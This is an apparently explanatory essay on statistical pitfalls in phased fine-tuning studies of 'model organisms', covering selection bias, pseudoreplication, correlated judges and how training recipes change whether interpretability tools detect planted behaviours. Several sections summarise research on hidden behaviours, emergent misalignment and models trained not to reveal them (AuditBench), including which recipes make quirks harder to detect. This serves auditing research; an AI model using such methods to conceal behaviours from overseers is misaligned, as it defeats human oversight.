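# Validating a chain of dependent experimental phases in fine-tuning studies

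## Why the phases of a fine-tuning study depend on one another

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to change how it responds. Companies use it to adapt a model to a product. Researchers also use it to give a model a behaviour they want to study, such as flattery or a false belief. A model given such a behaviour for study is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

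Work on model organisms usually runs in phases, and each phase uses something an earlier one produced. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of bringing up submarines. They checked that the different versions of each model showed the quirk about equally often, then measured how well four tools for examining a model's internal workings could reveal it. An early choice, such as which examples to train on, affects every later test, so three passes in a row can be much weaker evidence than three separate confirmations.

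### Recipes, runs and the statistics of a test

A recipe is every part of a training procedure that is not left to chance: the base model (the model before fine-tuning), the data, the training objective, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the software. A run is one execution of a recipe. The randomness in a run comes from its random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. A checkpoint is the trained model that a run produces.

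Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, treat a checkpoint as one sample from its recipe because runs of the same recipe can differ widely. They trained a detector of fabricated answers 59 times with the same recipe, changing only the seed. Most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but twelve fell below 0.70, several of them close to guessing.

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if the researchers drew a new sample of the same size. For an average of *n* independent measurements, it is their standard deviation divided by the square root of *n*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis being tested, usually that there is no effect. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues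 (2016) stress that these assumptions also cover how the analysis was conducted, for example that nobody chose to present the result because it looked good. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. For three independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

### An invented study in four phases

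Suppose a team wants a model organism that agrees with users' mistaken claims about medicine. This "agreement study" and its numbers are invented, but the design is ordinary. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each answer counts as agreement.

1. Phase 1 chooses a recipe. The team writes six recipes, runs each of them once and scores the six checkpoints on 200 prompts, each containing a mistaken medical claim. Agreement rates range from 19 to 31 percent, and the team keeps the checkpoint that scored 31.
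2. Phase 2 tests whether the behaviour is installed. On 500 new prompts of the same kind, the checkpoint agrees 140 times, or 28 percent. A control model, which the team trained in the same way on examples where the assistant corrects the user, agrees 100 times, or 20 percent.
3. Phase 3 tests whether the behaviour spreads to unrelated prompts, here mistaken claims about history, law and cooking.
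4. Phase 4 tests whether a detection tool, which works from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), can identify the behaviour.

Phases 2, 3 and 4 use the same checkpoint from phase 1. In phase 2, the difference from the control is 8 percentage points. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error is 2.7 points and the p-value is about 0.003. Phases 3 and 4 also give p-values below 0.05, so the team reports three passes.

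If three tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, all three would give false positives once in 8,000 studies (0.05³ = 0.000125), provided the tests are independent. If one fault, such as an odd checkpoint or a biased judge, is enough to produce all three passes, three misleading passes are about as likely as that fault.

### Inheritance, selection and shared instruments

The phases depend on one another most directly because they use the same checkpoint, or at least the same recipe. Training rarely changes only the intended behaviour, and any side effects carry over into later phases. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two versions of the cake-baking organism trained by different methods. Both showed the target behaviour 71 percent of the time, so an installation test could not distinguish them. In ordinary chat, however, one degenerated into repeating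 itself while the other responded normally. The logit lens, a tool that translates internal activations into words, also revealed words related to the planted behaviour more often in the version that responded normally. A team using the repetitive version would have judged the tool less effective.

Installation tests rarely check for such damage. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier works on model organisms, all of which measured the rate of the target behaviour, but none of which fully reported general chat ability. In the agreement study, a checkpoint that could no longer put together a correction might agree with everything, and Phase 3 would record this as spread.

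Retraining with a new seed before each phase would remove effects specific to a single run, but not the side effects of the recipe.

Selection creates a separate problem. The team kept the checkpoint with the highest score of six, and that score reflects the recipe's average performance plus chance variation in the training run and in the choice of prompts. Picking the highest score therefore favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. The new prompts in phase 2 remove any advantage the checkpoint got from the original prompts, but not any advantage from a lucky run, because phase 2 uses the same checkpoint.

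Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, document a winner of this kind. They fine-tuned models on pairs of mathematical skills and examined whether it matters which skill comes first. The largest difference in accuracy among six pairs was 0.062, which exceeded the 0.054 that a comparison with three seeds could resolve. When they repeated the identical procedure twice, the difference came out at +0.010 and then at −0.015. Any later phase that took the winning order as its starting point would have rested on an advantage that had vanished. (The size of this bias depends on the number of candidates and on how noisy their scores are.)

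Even if a team trains fresh checkpoints for every phase and selects nothing, the phases may still share prompts, datasets, a judge or a base model. A flaw in any of these can push several results in the same direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of harmful answers, and the rate stayed low when the risky training resumed. Together, these results suggested that bad behaviour is easy to remove and hard to bring back. But the dataset had shaped both findings, because its safe answers were much longer than its risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training made the model misbehave again.

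Judge models need particular scrutiny because the same judge often scores every phase. Adding judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine provided about as much independent information as 2.2 judges would. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one. A fixed judge may also make different errors on different models, a problem that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines for successive versions of AI agents. If the judge's errors differ between the checkpoint and its control, the comparison is biased, and adding prompts makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

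Sometimes a small early phase catches a flaw before it affects later ones. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, ran a five-phase study of prompting methods and began with just ten problems. The scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer, so it recorded "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. It misread about 15 percent of responses, and Khan fixed it before the next phase. But Szablewski and colleagues discovered only after their experiments that a dataset they had mixed into much of their training contained many duplicates.

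### The four scopes of a claim

What the team wants to claim determines whether these dependencies matter. The scope of a claim is what the result is about, and there are four distinct scopes.

| Scope | Example from the agreement study | What the team has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | This model agrees with mistaken medical claims more often than this control does. | Prompts |
| One recipe | Runs of this recipe tend to produce models that agree more often. | Prompts and seeds |
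| A family of recipes | Training of this kind produces the behaviour across a stated range of data, objectives and settings. | Prompts, seeds and recipes |
| Several base models | The same holds for base models of different sizes and from different developers. | Prompts, seeds, recipes and base models |

The p-value of 0.003 in phase 2 belongs in the first row and can provide little evidence about the second. Suppose, for example, the team runs the winning recipe four more times with fresh seeds, and the new checkpoints agree with 16, 19, 23 and 26 percent of the 500 prompts. Their average is 21 percent, with a standard error across runs of 2.2 points. The control agrees with 20 percent, and that figure comes from a single run.

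The original p-value is valid, and the first checkpoint does agree more often than the control. But the fresh runs of the recipe differ from the control by one point, with a standard error of more than two points, so they give no evidence that the recipe works.

The mistake, called pseudoreplication, is to count each prompt as a separate observation of the recipe. Phase 2 had 500 prompts but only one run, so the sample size for a claim about the recipe was one. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a network simulation that follows a million data packets in one run. Entering a million into the standard error formula gives a tiny result, although the experiment happened only once.

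A real example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and compared each with a control fine-tuned on secure code, using two seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on their alignment measure was 0.99 with the first seed (not statistically significant) and 2.06 with the second (p < 0.001). For Qwen3-30B-Base, the gaps were 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 (p < 0.001). A team that ran only the second seed could have published a very small p-value for either model, and the result would have been correct for its checkpoints. With results from both seeds, Schreiber and Goldstein classed the two models as partial cases.

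In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separated conclusions about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. They released 25 training runs of the language model BERT so that others could study the procedure. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same score can estimate either, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider population.

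Some papers do state their scope. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), which describes a system for retrieving past conversations, reports that its headline score of 0.6560 is an estimate for the method over five seeds and that the downloadable checkpoint may score differently. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) lists its eleven checkpoints and cautions against treating them as repeats of one recipe. Six are independent runs of the main recipe, one was trained further from one of those six, and four come from a different training set.

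### Why researchers still report each phase separately

The most obvious reason is the amount of training and evaluation required. Choi and colleagues calculate that reporting on one run takes one unit of training and evaluation. Showing with 90 percent confidence that a recipe fails in at most one run in ten takes at least 22 units, even if no run fails, and they recommend 22 or 59. In a survey of the model cards (the public description pages) of 300 fine-tuned models, the same researchers found only three that reported results from more than one training run.

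Reusing one checkpoint lowers the cost of research and lets different groups compare their results directly, as Sellam and colleagues note. Working in phases also saves money, because a cheap early test can show whether an expensive later one is worth running. Khan, for example, used 100-problem samples before paying for a full 1,317-problem benchmark.

Each test can be sound on its own. Phase 2 of the agreement study supports its claim about one checkpoint, and a company deciding whether to release that checkpoint may need no wider claim. A team that writes "this kind of training makes models agree with false claims" is making the broader claim two rows down the table, and testing more prompts will not be enough to support it.

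## How far training choices change the results of later tests

A team that has trained with only one recipe cannot tell how much its later results depend on that recipe. Since 2025, several groups have measured this dependence. In the most direct comparisons, researchers train the same behaviour into models in different ways, check that it looks about equally strong in each, and then run the same later test on every version. The results can differ enough that one version passes and another fails.

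### Equal behaviour, unequal detection

The broadest evidence comes from Szablewski and colleagues' July 2026 study, which covers 61 model organisms in its October revision. They used two small base models, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions.

The researchers compared seven training methods. Six of them fine-tune a model that has already finished its ordinary training. These six consist of three techniques, each run once with quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. In transcript training, the model imitates example conversations that show the quirk. In document training, it learns from texts such as news articles and advertisements that convey the quirk indirectly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses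 to favour the one with the quirk. For the seventh method, integrated DPO, the researchers added pairs showing the quirk to the preference dataset from OLMo's original training, where they made up less than 2.5 percent of about 378,000 pairs. The researchers consider this method more realistic because the model learns the quirk along with everything else.

A stronger quirk would be easier to detect whatever the method, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until each quirk appeared at roughly the same rate across versions. In the OLMo models, the cake-baking errors appeared in 23 to 31 percent of responses to relevant prompts, the Italian food preference in 9 to 15 percent, and the submarine quirk in 75 to 81 percent. Most versions came within about 6 percentage points of the integrated one.

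The researchers then applied four tools to each model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a second language model that describes activations in words.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model writes. Here the vector was the average difference between the organism and a reference model without the quirk, and a judge checked whether the resulting text gave the quirk away.
- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both turn activations into words, but the Jacobian lens first estimates how each layer's activations affect the last layer.

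They also tried sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable parts, but only one of twelve models scored above the noise level.

For a given quirk and tool, the most detectable version scored between 1.2 and 20.4 times as high as the least detectable one. The difference was especially large in the submarine models, where the logit lens at the last layer gave submarine-related words 69 percent of the probability in the version trained on transcripts alone and 3 percent in the integrated version. The integrated version mentioned submarines slightly more often (in 81 percent of responses, against 75 percent), so the strength of the behaviour cannot explain the difference.

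No training method was consistently the easiest to detect. Integrated DPO usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering, but not with the logit lens on the Italian food models. The order can change between layers even within one model family. The transcript-trained submarine model had the highest logit lens score of the five versions at the last layer, but the lowest at the layer before it.

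The data source and the base model also affected later results. When the team generated new submarine data with a language model instead of adapting an existing dataset, the quirk became harder to detect with every method and tool, and the ranking of the methods changed. When the team compared the two base models in four combinations of quirk and tool, the rankings were similar in two combinations and substantially different in the other two.

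The researchers also trained 96 further models by distillation, in which a student model learns from the responses of a teacher that already has the quirk. Of the two base models, each student used the one its teacher did not. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 percent of attempts on distilled models, compared with 41.1 percent on models trained directly. This drop of about 25 points is much larger than the sampling error in one model's score, which rests on 240 attempts and has a standard error of about 3 points at 40 percent accuracy if the attempts are independent. Distillation does not always lower the score. Students scored high when their teachers showed the quirk only because of a written instruction, although some of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated conversations.

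The order of the training data, by contrast, made little difference. The team trained each cake-baking OLMo model with the data in three different orders, and the detection scores for almost every set of three were close. This suggests that the gaps between methods are not just run-to-run variation, but the evidence is weak because the tools rarely detected the cake-baking quirk in any version, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The team lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other two quirks.

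In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of dependence in much larger models, though without matching behaviour rates. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They installed each behaviour through transcripts or documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it. A language model agent then tried to identify the behaviour using different tools.

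The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Almost all the improvement came from the document-trained models, where success reached 87 percent with one method of training against disclosure and 83 percent with the other. The gain on transcript-trained models was modest and largely disappeared under the stricter method. Tools that examine activations also helped on some document-trained models but made little difference on transcript-trained ones. A team that tested only one of these recipes could therefore have recommended such a tool or dismissed it, depending on the recipe.

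Part of the difference may arise because Sheshadri and colleagues refined the tools on twelve of the models, all of which had received the milder training against disclosure. The tools may therefore have suited those models best.

### What matching the behaviour rate leaves open

Matching behaviour rates rules out the simplest explanation for a difference in detection, which is that one model shows the behaviour more often. This improves on earlier comparisons but has limits.

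A match in percentage points can hide a large difference in proportion. The original OLMo model already favoured Italian food in 3 percent of responses. One trained version reached 9.2 percent and another 14.5. They are only about 5 points apart, but training added 6.2 points in one case and 11.5 in the other, nearly twice as much. (Some of this gap may be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.)

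The measured rate also varies between studies. Szablewski and colleagues reported around 30 percent for the cake-baking models, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 71 percent for the two cake-baking models from the same collection that the previous section described. The studies may have used different prompts, scoring rules or model versions. Two models that match on one set of prompts might not match on another.

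A single rate measures only one aspect of behaviour. Two OLMo submarine models trained on documents had rates close to the others, but a language model that read only their ordinary answers could often guess the quirk. The researchers excluded both from their main results. In a post about the study, Szablewski and colleagues write that they suspect the remaining models also differ in behaviour in ways the rate does not measure.

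Finally, researchers who match models on outcome can't also hold the training inputs constant. To bring the Italian food models to similar rates, the team trained the OLMo version with mixed DPO data on 256 examples, and the version with unmixed data on 2,560 examples at a tenth of the learning rate. Any difference between the two models could come from the mixing, the number of examples or the learning rate.

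This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which training method makes behaviours hard to detect. It matters much less to a team running a study in phases, because whatever caused the difference, two models passed the same installation test and then got different results from the same tool.

### Traces, side effects and a tool's success

One of the known properties that vary between recipes is a trace that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they translated this average into words,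 the words often revealed the training topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments".

An agent that could see these results and send five prompts to the models identified at least the broad subject of training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39 percent, using fifty prompts.

The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by always making cake-related text more likely, whatever the input. They tested this by removing the averaged difference from the activations. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace reflects overfitting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable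 traces. A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting a by-product of narrow training that a widely used chatbot would not have.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated example for every ten about the target. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect with a one-to-one mixture. When they used activation oracles, mixing lowered detection in four comparisons and raised it in two. Differences in behaviour strength may explain some of the disagreement. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs that Minder and colleagues were trying to install, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted their training to keep the behaviour rate steady.

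In *How to train your model organism*, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues propose checking an organism on five measures:

1. **Target behaviour:** how often the model shows the behaviour when it should, with a further check that it does not do so when the trigger is absent.
2. **Knowledge:** accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on a specialist test where relevant.
3. **Chat quality:** a judge model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks.
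4. **Natural reasoning:** how well a judge can distinguish the organism's written reasoning on maths problems from the base model's. An accuracy of 50 percent means it cannot.
5. **Natural activations:** the share of words related to the planted behaviour in the kind of average difference that Minder and colleagues used.

They first applied these measures to Pando, a public collection of models with hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The original models came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce target responses. Their chat quality was 86 percent of the base model's, and their natural reasoning score only 47 percent. Some had learned so thoroughly to answer with a single "yes" or "no" that they gave no explanation when asked for one, which leaves an auditor with less evidence.

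Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO, keeping the base model and the hidden rule the same. Knowledge, chat quality and natural reasoning all improved. They then tested nine interpretability tools and compared the change in each tool's success with the change in the validation scores. For the logit lens, the validation scores explained an additional 25 percent of the variation in the change in success. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that gained most in knowledge and chat quality. The p-value was far below 0.001, so the result would remain significant after correcting for testing nine tools.

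Comparing each model with its own retrained version is a good design because the difficulty of the rule stays constant. But the result is still a correlation, because the researchers did not raise chat quality by itself and observe the effect on the tool. Switching from SFT to DPO changed many things at once, and one of the other changes may have affected both chat quality and the tool.

The second part of their evidence is weaker. In 19 models from the collection by Szablewski and colleagues, the success of the logit lens correlated with knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). If the models were independent, the approximate 95 percent interval would be 0.47 to 0.90 for the highest correlation and 0.17 to 0.82 for the lowest. These intervals are too narrow, because the models share just three quirks and one base model. This evidence is also observational, because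 the validation scores were not assigned at random.

In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical questions, and examined 163 models that had all passed the installation test. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Validation scores can therefore be related to how much of a behaviour a tool detects, but the direction of the relationship depends on the behaviour and the measure.

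### Recipes that diverge after further training

The later phase in these examples was a detection tool. Many studies instead train the model again, for instance to see whether safety training removes a planted behaviour. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, May 2026) showed that in this case, too, models that look the same before the later training can end up very different after it.

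Researchers trained language models in three stages: pretraining on general web text, post-training on a target subject such as music, and fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry. In some versions, they also added up to one full copy of the target subject's data to pretraining. They measured performance by loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text, so lower is better.

When post-training continued until the model stopped improving, the music loss was nearly the same however much music the model had seen in pretraining. The pretraining recipes would have looked equivalent if tested at that point. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining kept more of what they had learned about it.

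In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the total music data constant and varied how they split it between pretraining and post-training. Saving all of it for post-training gave the best score at the handoff, but moving some into pretraining gave the best score after the chemistry training. A team that chose its recipe by the handoff score would therefore have picked one that scored lower after the chemistry training.

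To explain this, the researchers analysed a simple two-layer linear network. Suppose the strength of one feature is the product *ab*, with one weight in each layer, and the correct strength is *σ*. With learning rate *η*, each training step changes the weights by

Δ*a* = *ηb*(*σ* − *ab*) and Δ*b* = *ηa*(*σ* − *ab*).

If *a* and *b* are both zero, neither changes, however useful the feature would be. A model that has not started to learn a music-specific feature in pretraining therefore cannot learn it in post-training. Instead, it lowers its music loss by altering features it also uses for other subjects, and the chemistry training then overwrites them. If music makes up a fraction *α* of the pretraining mixture, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is *ασ*. If *ασ* is large enough for the network to learn the feature, post-training can build on it. Chemistry examples do not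 activate this feature, so the chemistry training does not change it.

Real language models are not linear, so this explains how the effect could arise but does not prove that it does. The experiments also used models that are small by current standards (135 million and 1 billion parameters), and they measured text prediction rather than a planted behaviour. They are still relevant to a study in phases, because a difference between recipes that a test did not find appeared in a later phase.

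### Why the installation test misses these differences

An installation test reduces a model to one number. In the agreement study, many different models could have scored the same 28 percent. The result of phase 4 depends on other properties, such as the traces in the activations, the layer where they are strongest and the fluency of the answers. Passing phase 2 would determine that result only if the detection tool's score depended only on the agreement rate.

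Wang and colleagues show this with a technique called merging, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned model and its base model:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(base) + *q* *W*(fine-tuned).

At *q* = 1 the result is the fully fine-tuned model, and at *q* = 0 it is the base model. For one model with the age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers roughly unchanged, at 72 to 76 percent. At 0.6, the rate fell below the threshold for counting the bias as installed. Over the whole range, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the base model's level. A team that checked only the bias rate would have had no reason to prefer any value between 0.8 and 1, even though the choice changes the model used in every later phase.

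More measurements at the gate would catch some of these differences, such as a model that can no longer hold a conversation, but not differences in properties that nobody has thought to measure. The handoff results of Feng and colleagues also suggest that some differences may only become visible in the later phase. In the agreement study, two recipes might both reach 28 percent, yet one might pass phase 4 and the other fail. The team can only be sure by running phase 4 on both.

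### Which recipes count as realistic

A developer of detection tools could object that much of this variation does not matter, because nobody will deploy a model that repeats itself or one trained only on false facts about cakes. If a tool works on models that resemble deployed ones, its results on strange laboratory models are irrelevant, whether good or bad.

This argument is partly right. It justifies leaving out damaged model organisms and giving little weight to a tool's bad result on one of them. But applying it requires deciding which training recipes are realistic, and the researchers who have tried to do so disagree.

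| Source | What they treat as realistic | What they do or recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Traces as weak as those from broad training | Mix in as much unrelated data as possible while the behaviour still installs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | A model that does not reveal its behaviour when asked | Train the model against disclosure |
| Szablewski and colleagues | A behaviour learned during ordinary post-training | Put the behaviour into the original preference data |
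| Wang and colleagues | Abilities, reasoning and activations close to the base model's | Use DPO, avoid adding chat data without another reason, and merge towards the base model |

Some of this advice conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend adding unrelated data to reduce traces, but Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the model's reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's in all six of their comparisons, partly because the model picked up the chat dataset's formatting. The definitions can also lead to different conclusions about interpretability tools. The integrated models that Szablewski and colleagues consider more realistic were usually harder to interpret, whereas Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the base model were easier to interpret with the logit lens.

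None of these groups claims to have settled the matter. Szablewski and colleagues expect even integrated training to give significantly different results from a fully realistic method. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are proxies for realism, and that researchers could optimise for the measures and neglect realism itself.

A company examining its own model has an advantage over an outside researcher because it knows how it trained the model. But it did not plan the unwanted behaviour it is looking for, so it does not know what training would produce it. It has to guess whether such a behaviour would come from a few bad examples in a huge dataset, a badly designed reward or something else, and each guess requires a different model organism.

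The people who build a benchmark or run a study decide which training recipes count as realistic, and sometimes they also built the tool being tested. That is acceptable if they give their reasons and choose the recipes before they see how the tool performs. If they choose afterwards, they can dismiss a recipe as "unrealistic" because the tool failed on it. Even if they choose beforehand, one recipe is not enough. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the source of the submarine data, keeping the behaviour and the training method the same, and got different detection scores. Any reasonable definition of realism is likely to include several recipes that differ at least as much as theirs did.

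## Choosing a recipe without biasing the tests that follow

Most teams that try several recipes carry forward the one with the highest score. This is reasonable because, if the scores are equally noisy, the top-scoring recipe is the most likely to be the best. But the evidence is biased if the team then uses that score, or the checkpoint that produced it, to show that the recipe works.

### How much luck the best of six contains

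A recipe's score has two parts,

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*,

where *μ* is the recipe's average over many runs and *ε* is the luck of one run. Suppose all six recipes in the agreement study have the same *μ*, and the luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, or 3 percentage points. (The four fresh runs of the winning recipe had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but four runs are too few to tell 4.4 from 3.) The recipe with the highest score is then simply the one with the luckiest run.

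To see how lucky, measure *ε* in standard deviations. One run falls below *x* with probability Φ(*x*), the normal distribution function, so all six fall below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)⁶. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest of the six, and its average is

∫ *x* · 6*φ*(*x*)Φ(*x*)⁵ d*x* ≈ 1.27,

where *φ* is the normal density. The best score therefore exceeds the truth by 1.27 × 0.03 = 0.038 on average. By symmetry the worst score falls short by the same amount, so the average gap between best and worst is about 2.53 standard deviations, or 0.076, although the recipes are identical in quality.

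| Equally good recipes | Average excess of the best score | Average gap, best to worst | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points | 10% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 5.1 points | 14% |
| 6 | 3.8 points | 7.6 points | 26% |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 9.2 points | 40% |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 11.2 points | 64% |

The last column assumes that the team tests every recipe against a fixed benchmark, that none of them truly beats it, and that the tests are independent. For six recipes the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. Testing only the winner does not lower this figure, because the highest score also has the smallest p-value. If any recipe passes, the winner does. (Comparing all six with one shared control would make the tests correlated and the chance somewhat lower.)

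The bias is largest when the recipes are equally good. Real recipes differ in quality, which reduces the bias. The winner's luck can never exceed the largest luck among the six, so selection adds at most 3.8 points on average. If one recipe is far better than the rest, it wins whether or not its run was lucky, and its score is almost unbiased.

The choice of prompts also adds random error. With 200 prompts and an agreement rate near 25 percent, it gives each score a standard error of about 3.1 points. If this error is independent across recipes, the combined standard deviation is 4.3 points, the best score is 5.4 points too high on average, and the gap between best and worst averages 10.9 points. Because the six recipes answered the same prompts, some of the error is shared and cancels out when they are compared. Even so, the team's 12-point gap, from 19 to 31 percent, is not much wider than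 six equally good recipes could produce by chance.

The winner's rate fell from 31 percent to 28 percent on new prompts, and new runs of the same recipe averaged 21 percent. Each figure is uncertain by 2 points or more, but both later rates are lower than the first, as we would expect from selection bias.

Phase 3 measures spread to other subjects, so the selection affects it only if spread and agreement are correlated. If the phase 1 score and the spread rate correlate at *ρ* across runs, the chosen checkpoint's spread will be too high by about *ρ* × 1.27 standard deviations, or 0.63 when *ρ* = 0.5. The team cannot estimate *ρ* because it ran each recipe only once. Had it tried the detection tool on all six checkpoints and kept the one where the tool worked best, the phase 4 result would be biased by the full 1.27 standard deviations. It is therefore safer to choose a recipe on a measure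 that no later phase tests.

### How small a difference a search can detect

More runs per recipe reduce the luck in each score. Chen and colleagues, whose study of mathematical skills covers 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models, define the resolution of a comparison as the smallest true difference that the team would detect with 80 percent probability, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the team runs each of two recipes *k* times, the resolution is

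*δ* = 2.80 *σ* √(2/*k*),

where *σ* is the run-to-run standard deviation. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent test, and 0.84, for the 80 percent power.

With *σ* at 3 points, one run of each recipe gives a resolution of 11.9 points. Four runs of each give 5.9 points, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 16 runs of each. These figures exclude uncertainty from the prompts and assume that the team picked both recipes before seeing any scores.

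If the true differences are all smaller than the resolution, the ranking is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where all *m* recipes are equally good, a repeat of the whole search picks the same winner with probability 1/*m*, which would be one time in six in the agreement study. The difference between any two given recipes keeps its sign only half the time. The gap between the best and worst scores still grows with the number of recipes, roughly as 2*σ*√(2 ln *m*) for large searches. For six recipes, this formula gives 3.8 standard deviations, well above the exact value of 2.53.

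They also state in their proposition that when recipes do differ, this chance gap is added to the true gap. The proof sketch does not establish this, and it does not always hold for a small search. Suppose one of six recipes is 30 points better than the middle four and another is 30 points worse. These two would come first and last in almost every search, so the gap between them would average the true 60 points, with no chance gap added.

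The study's top result, a training-order effect of 0.062, vanished in two reruns, as expected in the equal-quality case. The standard deviation across the original run and the two reruns was 0.036, so a comparison of two single runs could detect only differences of 0.144 or more. For the other five pairs of skills, the median standard deviation was 0.008, which makes the smallest detectable difference 0.031.

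Chen and colleagues conclude from this contrast that searches tend to select the noisiest comparisons. The reasoning is sound. If six recipes are equally good, but one has a standard deviation of 6 points and the others 2, the noisier one will have the highest score in about 35 percent of searches, compared with 17 percent if all were equally noisy. The evidence is weaker, because the other five pairs had only two executions each, and a standard deviation from two values is very imprecise.

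Some effects persist when an experiment is rerun. In another experiment, half of the training answers gave numbers as numerals and the other half spelled them out. Training on the two halves in sequence, instead of mixing them, raised accuracy under the second format by 0.099. When the researchers rebuilt the dataset twice with new random splits, the gains were 0.126 and 0.083.

### What a valid test of a winner requires

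Statisticians call the general problem selective inference. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, explain it with a simple example. Many research groups each measure an effect with a standard error of 1, and they follow up only the estimates whose absolute value exceeds 1. Suppose the true effects are all zero. An estimate then exceeds 1 in absolute value 31.7 percent of the time, and it exceeds 1.96, the usual cutoff for a 5 percent test, 5 percent of the time. Among the estimates that the groups follow up, the share that wrongly passes is

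0.05 / 0.317 ≈ 0.16.

The error rate for the tests that researchers actually carry out is therefore 16 percent. To bring it back to 5 percent, they need a cutoff of 2.41, which a null estimate exceeds with probability 0.05 × 0.317, or 1.6 percent. Fithian and colleagues draw from this the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

Confidence intervals have the same problem. In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review from April 2026, Neufeld, Perry and Witten simulated 2,000 datasets and computed an ordinary 90 percent interval for the top candidate in each. When no candidate had a real effect, fewer than 1 percent of the intervals contained the true value. With a medium effect, 78 percent did, and with a strong effect, 89 percent did. If six recipes were equally good, the interval for the top scorer would contain the true value about 74 percent of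 the time.

A common correction is to widen every interval to account for the number of candidates. It works on average, but it is most likely to leave a team overconfident when the team has chosen the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a real effect among many with none. The corrected 90 percent intervals contained the true value 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent when the wrong candidate had won.

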